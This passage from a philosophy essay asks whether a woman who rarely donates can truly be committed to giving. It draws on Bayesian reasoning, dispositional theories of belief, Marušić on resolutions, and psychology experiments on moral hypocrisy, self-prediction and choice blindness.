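Evidence of this kind can add up quickly. Suppose Clara's sister starts out 80% sure that Clara is committed. She thinks a committed person would miss any given month with probability 0.2 and an uncommitted person with probability 0.9, independently of other months. When Clara misses a month, her sister multiplies 0.8 by 0.2 to get 0.16, and 0.2 by 0.9 to get 0.18. The probability that Clara is committed is now 0.16 divided by the total, 0.34, or about 47%. Her sister repeats the calculation for each further miss, starting from the updated probability.

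| Months missed in a row | Committed | Not committed | Probability that Clara is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.162 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.1458 | 4% |

A payment raises the odds that Clara is committed by a larger factor than a miss lowers them. A committed person pays with probability 0.8 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.1, so a payment multiplies the odds by 8, while a miss divides them by 4.5. If Clara paid in the fourth month, her sister's estimate of the probability that she is committed would rise from 4% to 26%. Another payment in the fifth month would raise it to 74%.

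A missed month should not change how confident we are that a person is committed if she was equally likely to miss it whether or not she was. Suppose Clara loses her job, and anyone without a job would miss the next month with probability 0.95, committed or not. If her sister was 80% sure that Clara was committed before that month, she should still be 80% sure after Clara misses it. This matches Tapınç's view that failures a person could not prevent don't count against her.

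If Clara's sister applies the same method to all 60 months, the chance that Clara is committed comes out at less than one in a billion billion billion. She shouldn't be that sure, because the method assumes that the months are independent. If Clara spent a year paying off a debt she was ashamed of, the twelve misses that year have one cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

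The figure of 0.2 is also open to dispute. Bilgrami thinks that even frequent failure can leave a commitment intact, so he might put it much higher. The closer it gets to 0.9, the weaker the evidence a miss provides. Her sister could do better than guess if she knew of measured gaps between what people say they value and what they do.

Clara's sister has also assumed that Clara is either committed or not. The announcement of a talk by Paul in Bilkent University's *Philosophy colloquium* describes a notion of commitment that comes in degrees and involves far more than blocking temptation. On that view, her sister should ask how committed Clara is. Six payments in 60 months might be what one would expect from someone who is slightly committed.

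### Evidence of a commitment or part of it

In the sister's calculation, the missed months are evidence of something else, as spots are evidence of measles. Conduct may be more closely connected with commitment than that. A pianist who hasn't touched a piano for a year is out of practice, and we can say so without estimating a probability.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends such a view of belief. To believe something, he argues, is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we associate with believing it, other things being equal. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* extends the idea to attitudes like loving, trusting and valuing. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explains that Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies belief with a surface pattern, while deep accounts identify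 it with whatever causes that pattern.

If commitment is something deep, the calculation is the right sort of method, even if its figures are rough. If it is superficial in Schwitzgebel's sense, Clara's tendency to pay is part of the commitment itself. Her bank statements would still be evidence in one respect, because a tendency may not show in unusual circumstances, such as when she has no job. But she is unlikely to have a tendency to pay that almost never shows over 60 mostly ordinary paydays.

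Schwitzgebel's account also allows for cases with no clear answer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are equally intelligent but act as if their own were superior. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. Some people's commitments may be like this. Imagine a donor who says she is committed to giving a tenth of her pay. She has paid in 30 months out of 60, feels bad about the others and plans her holidays as if she had only nine tenths of her pay to spend. Her statement may be neither quite true nor quite false.

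Clara is a clearer case. She says the right things and has the warm feelings and some of the guilt, but she neither pays nor plans to. We might give a good deal of weight to what someone says and feels when deciding what she believes. But a commitment is meant to guide conduct against temptation, so what Clara does on payday should count for more than how she feels.

Tapınç rejects a dispositional account of commitment, at least in an extreme form. If Zoe ate the burger just because of a stronger disposition, it would be hard to explain why she regrets it or why she is proud when she resists. Schwitzgebel can partly answer this objection because he counts tendencies to feel as well as to act. Bruxvoort (2023), writing about resolutions, asks why a second intention or desire should withstand temptation any better than the first, when temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Bruxvoort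 concludes that people need resolve, a virtue that consists partly of dispositions to deliberate and desire in line with their resolutions. But Tapınç also says that people keep up their commitments by making further decisions, and Clara would still have to make her next decision even if her tendencies were fully described.

### Resolving against the evidence

Clara can't change what she did on the last 60 paydays, but she can decide what to do on the next one. In an interview with 3:16 AM, *evidence agency and bad faith*, Berislav Marušić says there is something wrong with seeing people, including oneself, as objects of prediction. If Clara heard her sister's figure of 4% and concluded that there was no point in deciding anything, she would be treating her own conduct as something she could only predict, like the weather.

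In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) asks what people should believe when they decide to do something despite evidence that they may fail. A smoker who decides to quit throws away his cigarettes, tells his family that he won't smoke any more and moves his dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. He has also read that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they stop for good. Believing that he won't smoke again would go against this evidence, but Marušić thinks that if he doesn't believe it, his decision isn't serious. He couldn't sincerely tell his family that he won't smoke any more, and it would be hard to see why he moved the reservation.

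Marušić's solution depends on quitting being up to the smoker, in the sense that he will fail only if he stops trying. Marušić holds that when something is up to us in this way, we may settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons for doing it. The evidence still bears on whether the resolution is sensible and how to carry it out, but it doesn't settle whether we will keep it. The requirement that the outcome be up to us limits wishful thinking. A man can't justify believing in God by his wish that God exist, for example, since God's existence isn't up to him.

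Clara can't use it to justify what she tells her colleague either, because she can't now decide whether she has been committed for the last five years. She can decide whether to give a tenth from now on, so Marušić could allow her to resolve to do it, and to believe that she will, despite her record. Tapınç doesn't dispute Marušić's view of resolving, and says only that knowing one is committed takes evidence. *Agency and Evidence*, which Marušić wrote with John Schwenkler, similarly grants that a rational person may conclude that she will do something difficult and still not know that she will, because the evidence that she might fail keeps her from knowing it.

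The smoker's dinner reservation also suggests how Clara's sister could look for evidence before the next payday. If Clara says that she will give a tenth from now on, and the same week signs a lease that she can afford only on her full pay, she doesn't seem to expect to give it. Marušić would then have to say that she isn't sincere, even if she thinks she is. A reviewer asked him whether someone could sincerely assert something while wrongly believing that she believed it, and he answered in a footnote that she would be insincere without knowing it. Taylor uses "sincere" more broadly, for anyone who means what she says at the time.

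Marušić's view makes precautions look slightly odd, because if Clara really believes that she will pay every month, she seems not to need a standing order. Marušić answers that a precaution is worth taking because it makes a difficult thing easier. This is enough to justify a standing order, which takes ten minutes to set up, but not to justify a gambler giving up his friends because they all spend their evenings at the casino. Giving them up would make it easier to stop gambling, but he might reasonably prefer to keep them and try harder, unless he thought he would probably fail that way. He has to look at his record as an outsider would to see that he needs to stay away. Clara's record should similarly discourage her from relying on remembering to pay.

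## Experiments on what people say they value

Psychologists have measured some gaps between what people say they value and what they do, but they have seldom asked whether the participants had a commitment in the first place. Participants who show a gap may have had no commitment, or only a weak one. They may also have predicted their own behavior badly, changed their minds, or told the experimenter what they thought he wanted to hear.

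### Predicting one's own generosity

Most people think they are kinder than their peers. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether this is because people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Students at Cornell University predicted what they and other students would do when being generous or cooperative meant giving something up.

In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. In another, they predicted whether they would cooperate with a partner in a game or betray him. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports the results of both. *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) gives the figures for a third study, on donating to charity from a $5 participation fee.

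| | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Give from a $5 fee | About half | About $1.80 | $1.53 |

The gifts in the third study totaled $19.89, so only about 13 students can have been giving, and a different 13 might easily have given more or less. But in all three studies, the students were much too optimistic about themselves while being roughly right about other people.

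The best explanation for the gap between the students' predictions and actual purchases is that the students forecast their own behavior wrongly. In the procedure that Dunning describes, one group predicts and a comparable group faces the real choice, so a change of mind between the two can't explain the gap. The students may have wanted to look generous, since they could predict a purchase without spending any money, and paying them for accurate predictions would have helped to rule this out. However, they had not claimed to be committed to anything. Someone who wrongly expects to buy a daffodil next week is mistaken about what she will do, and she may never have had any convictions about charity.

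*On the psychology of self-prediction* gives two reasons why people's predictions about themselves go wrong: they imagine future events in a simplified and idealized form, and they rely too much on the goals they have when they make the prediction. They may also favour evidence for the conclusion they would like, which would make the prediction partly wishful and closer to self-deception than to an ordinary miscalculation.

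Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, a summary of later experiments on self-righteousness, reports that people see a bigger difference between themselves and others in unethical acts than in ethical ones, so they feel "less evil than thou" more than "holier than thou." This is partly because they judge themselves by their intentions, as Clara does when she counts the months in which she meant to give.

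In a study of voting that Dunning describes, knowing their own intentions gave students little advantage over strangers in predicting whether they would vote. Of the students, 90% said they would vote and 61% did. The correlation between prediction and conduct was 0.51 for the students themselves and 0.48 for strangers who knew just five facts about a student's attitude to the election. Roommates and parents are better than students themselves at predicting how long a student's romance will last.

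Dunning thinks people accept that circumstances affect others but believe their own conduct depends on their intentions. In one experiment, people did not think a service that offered savings tips and monitored their spending would help them keep to a budget, because they thought what mattered was how firmly they intended to save. When the researchers assigned people to the service at random, about 11% more of them reached their goals. Clara may think much the same about standing orders.

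### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

In the best-known experiments on moral hypocrisy, participants make a choice rather than forecast one. Batson and colleagues (1997, *In a Very Different Voice*) asked 80 female students to assign two tasks, one with rewards and one that was dull, between themselves and another participant. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 took the one with rewards.

In another version, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of them got the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. If the ten who flipped had followed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1 in 93. They also tended to see their own actions as more moral than the other students saw theirs.

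*Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) contrasts two motives for acting morally: moral integrity, which is the wish to be moral, and what Batson calls moral hypocrisy, which is the wish to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. Batson found little evidence of integrity in his experiments. His results favour the explanation that the students had no commitment to fairness, or one too weak to outweigh a small temptation. A wish to please the experimenter might explain why half of them flipped the coin, but it doesn't explain why they took the better task whatever the coin showed.

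A student who wanted to appear moral to the experimenter resembles Victor, while one who wanted to appear moral to herself resembles Clara. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* describes two ways a person can fool herself. She can misperceive what she did, perhaps by deciding after the flip that heads meant she won, or she can avoid comparing what she did with her standards. Labelling the coin clearly ruled out the first, but the results were still unfair. The results were fair when the students were made more self-aware, so that they compared their conduct with their standards.

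This supports the second way, which resembles leaving one's bank statements unopened. But self-awareness helped only when the students already had moral standards in mind. Otherwise, it led them to adjust their standards to fit their conduct, and they acted less morally. So if a friend makes Clara think hard about herself, she might just decide that a tenth was always an unreasonable amount.

Batson, Thompson and Chen tested two alternative explanations in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* and found no support for either. One was that the students had failed to think about fairness, and the other was that the high moral ratings came from students who had won the flip honestly.

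*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three further studies, with 256 participants, which suggest that hypocrites are not deceiving themselves. Participants could let an apparently fair coin decide how to divide money, but were willing to do so only if they could fudge the result. Someone who chooses the coin for that reason probably has some idea that they are going to cheat. The participants who acted hypocritically also tended to value conformity, which fits a wish to look good to others. The argument isn't conclusive, since in Mele's account of self-deception a wish can steer a person without her noticing, and might lead her to choose a coin she can fudge. But the simpler explanation is that these people knew they were going to cheat.

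The students in these experiments did not first say that they were committed to fairness. They may have thought of themselves as fair, as most of us do, but researchers would have to ask them about their commitment to study whether they were wrong to believe they had it.

### Promises and a convenient excuse

In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak (2025) had people commit themselves beforehand. His laboratory experiment had 254 students, most of them in pairs. Each could take £10 and leave their partner nothing, or take £6 and leave their partner £6. Some pairs could first exchange prewritten messages promising to do their best to bring about the equal division. In three quarters of these pairs, both partners promised.

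Students could choose between the two divisions only after counting the ones in 15 small grids of ones and zeros. If time ran out first, the computer picked a division at random. Some students had five minutes, which was far more than they needed. Others learned, after they had promised, that the computer might cut them off at any second within that time. A student in the second group could break the promise and let the partner think the computer had picked the division.

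Among students who had exchanged promises and finished the counting task, 24.2% broke their promise when they had no excuse, compared with 51.1% when they had one. Changes of mind unrelated to being found out don't explain the difference, because they should have been equally common in both groups. Some students evidently cared much more about looking trustworthy than about keeping their word. If they deceived anyone, it was their partners, because each of them had finished the task and personally picked the £10.

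Students could have deceived themselves more subtly by counting slowly until the computer cut them off, which would have given them an even chance of £10 without ever deciding to break a promise. Grubiak looked for this and didn't find it. Students who had been able to exchange messages and had the excuse available took 103 seconds on average, compared with 102 for students who had the same excuse but no messages and 111 for a control group with no partner to cheat.

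Grubiak also found that communication led more students to choose the equal division even when the excuse was available, 37.9% with messages compared with 18.9% without. He suggests that some people value keeping promises. If so, their commitments held even though they could have broken them easily and without anyone knowing.

This is good evidence that people don't readily deceive themselves in this particular way, but weaker evidence about self-deception in general. Counting slowly is only one method, and students may have avoided it because they didn't want to feel incompetent at an easy task. Grubiak thinks this is unlikely to have mattered much, because people in another recent experiment made simple errors when doing so benefited them. The students also had only a few minutes in which to deceive themselves, while Clara has had five years, with a heating bill every winter. A student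 could also promise sincerely without taking the kind of lasting stand that Clara claims to have taken.

### Values that people call absolute

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) reported seven experiments on protected values, which are values that people say they would not trade for any benefit, however great.

In the first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 situations, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or electing a politician who has made racist comments. The students called 57% of these unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of a benefit great enough. They thought of one for about half of the values they had called absolute, but withdrew only 10% of their absolute answers.

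A later online experiment with 63 people had a better comparison, because some participants looked for exceptions to only half of the items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items and hardly changed on the others (46% to 47%). Across the experiment, people who thought of an exception kept their absolute answer about half the time, which is odd if they had understood "no matter how great the benefits" literally.

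Absolute values also weakened when the harm became small or unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine approving a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. In some cases, people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then. They still approved it in 43% of those cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

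If avoiding a harm mattered infinitely more than any benefit, even a tiny chance of that harm would be unacceptable. But people may treat one chance in ten million as no chance at all, so Baron and Leshner also varied how many times the harm would occur, from one to 125. People who said they held an absolute value were more willing to accept one occurrence than 125, although the value as stated ruled out both.

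Baron and Leshner call these values "strong opinions, weakly held". The results could also mean that people hold them firmly but describe them badly. A man who says he would never lie may be strongly committed to honesty but have overlooked exceptions such as surprise parties. He would then be mistaken only about exactly what he is committed to. Some participants may instead have changed their minds, which a convincing exception would justify.

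A wish to please the experimenter probably explains little of this. The interviewer in the first experiment did hint that some answers might be mistaken. But in a third experiment, where the questionnaire pressed people in the same way, they stopped treating 40% of the values as absolute when they found an exception, compared with only 5% of those for which they looked for an exception and found none. If pressure alone had been enough, the second figure should have been higher.

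Baron and Leshner say their experiments have no bearing on how people behave. They think people who hold such values surely violate them, and that feeling guilty afterwards may show the values are real. The experiments test what happens when someone thinks about her principle for a few minutes, so Clara could pass every test without giving anyone money.

### Defending the opposite answer

In the most surprising of these experiments, reported in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles on a scale from 1 to 9. The other half rated statements about current disputes, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Neither group was given a new argument or exception to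 consider.

A slip of paper with some of the statements on it was lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, uncovering the same statements with their meaning reversed next to the participants' ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, and two of the three had been reversed.

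Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, including some they mentioned only when the experimenter questioned them afterwards. When they caught one, they usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three independent readers judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

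Participants had also rated how strong their moral opinions were in general. Those who claimed strong opinions were no better at noticing the trick. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the particular statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Politically active people who rated current disputes noticed more reversals than those who rated principles.

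Hall and colleagues doubt that their participants were just being polite. The researchers had told them that they had no agenda, and a person can easily say that she ticked the wrong box. The participants also seemed truly surprised when they learned about the trick. But someone who sees her own mark beside a statement has some evidence that she agrees with it, and may trust the page more than her memory. She could then find the best arguments for that position, as a barrister does.

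She may also have changed her mind. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of the new opinions might have lasted without the debriefing. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the basic effect in a variety of domains, and that people can come to prefer the option they had turned down. If a participant's opinion did change in this way, it changed because of a piece of sticky paper. Like Ruth, who supports strikes on Fridays and opposes them on Sundays, she didn't see a reason to change.

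The study therefore supports the view that many of the participants had only a weak commitment on these questions, or none. They need not have been deceiving themselves, because people can agree with a statement without claiming to be committed to it, and many have an opinion about e-mail monitoring that they would give up without much regret. The most relevant finding for self-deception is that people who said they had strong moral opinions were as easy to fool as the other participants. Even this may overstate their self-deception a little, since someone could be devoted to their church and have no firm view on whether morality should vary between cultures.

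### Ethics professors

Ethics professors have thought about their principles for longer than most people. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity and answering students' e-mails, and could check the answers on some of these against direct evidence.

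The ethicists had stricter standards on some matters. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of the eight matters.

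These percentages alone don't establish that many ethicists eat what they condemn. Since 60% and 37% add up to less than 100%, the two groups need not overlap, and one dinner doesn't establish a regular habit. The survey fits weakness of will, but it also fits having no commitment, as with Holton's man who has never intended to give up meat. An ethicist who admits she has no such commitment isn't mistaken about herself.

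Schwitzgebel and Rust also found that, compared with the other groups, ethicists' conduct matched their standards most closely on voting and least closely on giving to charity. Perhaps voting is easier to live up to because it happens on a fixed date and takes an hour, whereas giving to charity has no clear end point.

### People who say they follow their beliefs

What people say about their convictions can still be informative. In *Assessing Individual Differences in the Degree to Which People are Committed to Following Their Beliefs*, Maxwell-Smith and Esses (2012) developed a questionnaire to measure how important people feel it is to follow beliefs that express their values. Its 24 items cover whether people see their beliefs as part of who they are, as a guide to what they do, as indisputably correct, and as worth following whatever the consequences. Among students at the University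 of Western Ontario, answers to these items were consistent with one another.

The scores predicted conduct in two studies. High scorers were more likely to report having acted on their beliefs in the past month and year, and more likely to act on them when the researchers gave them an opportunity. The second result is more convincing. A person with a flattering picture of herself might give herself a high score and also overestimate her past good deeds, so the first result could arise even if high scorers had done no more than anyone else.

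Maxwell-Smith and Esses also cite earlier work by Robert Abelson, who found that people who reported strong convictions on a range of issues tended to have more stable attitudes over time. This seems slightly at odds with the clipboard study, in which claiming strong moral opinions made no difference. But the two kinds of study measured different things. Someone may hold the same political views for twenty years, and march for them, yet fail to notice that a word has changed on a form she filled in five minutes ago.

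The scores also don't show whether any one person is right about herself. A questionnaire can rank people fairly well even if most of them overrate themselves. In the voting study, students who said they would vote were more likely to vote than the others, but almost a third of the votes students predicted were never cast. Clara might score higher than her colleague and give more than he does, yet still be wrong that she is committed to giving a tenth.

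### What a better experiment would need

Each of these experiments lacks evidence that would help to choose between the explanations. Most involved observing each person only once or twice, which isn't enough to distinguish a lasting commitment from a passing mood. Researchers in the daffodil study asked people for a prediction but not whether they were committed, and those in the clipboard study asked for opinions but didn't observe conduct outside the conversation.

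Suppose researchers recruited several hundred people who said they were committed to giving away a fixed share of their pay, and followed their bank records for two years. At the start, the researchers would ask participants to predict how often they would give, and pay some of them for accurate predictions. Every few months, they would ask whether the participants were still committed. They would offer everyone a standing order for the donations, and at the end they would show participants their records. They would also show each participant a disguised copy of her own record and say it was a stranger's.

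| Explanation | What the researchers would expect |
|---|---|
| No commitment | Few payments even in easy months, no interest in a standing order, and no attempt to do better after seeing the record |
| A weak commitment | Regular payments in easy months that stop when money is tight |
| A wrong forecast | Too high a prediction, followed by a lower one and perhaps a standing order once the record is known |
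| A changed mind | Regular payments for a time, and then a statement that the commitment is over |
| A wish to please | Smaller claims in private, or when accuracy pays |
| Self-deception | Excuses for one's own record, but a harsh verdict on the stranger's |

The disguised record is meant to separate self-deception from an honest mistake. A participant who misunderstands what commitment involves should make the same mistake about the stranger. If she says that the stranger is plainly not committed but that her own missed months don't count, she is applying her standards unevenly, and a likely reason is that she wants to think well of herself.

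Even this design would leave some people hard to classify, such as someone who has a weak commitment and also deceives herself about how strong it is. Some participants might give more than they otherwise would, at least for the first few months, because they know researchers can see their accounts. The researchers would also need permission to look, and people who prefer not to open their own bank statements may be the least willing to grant it.
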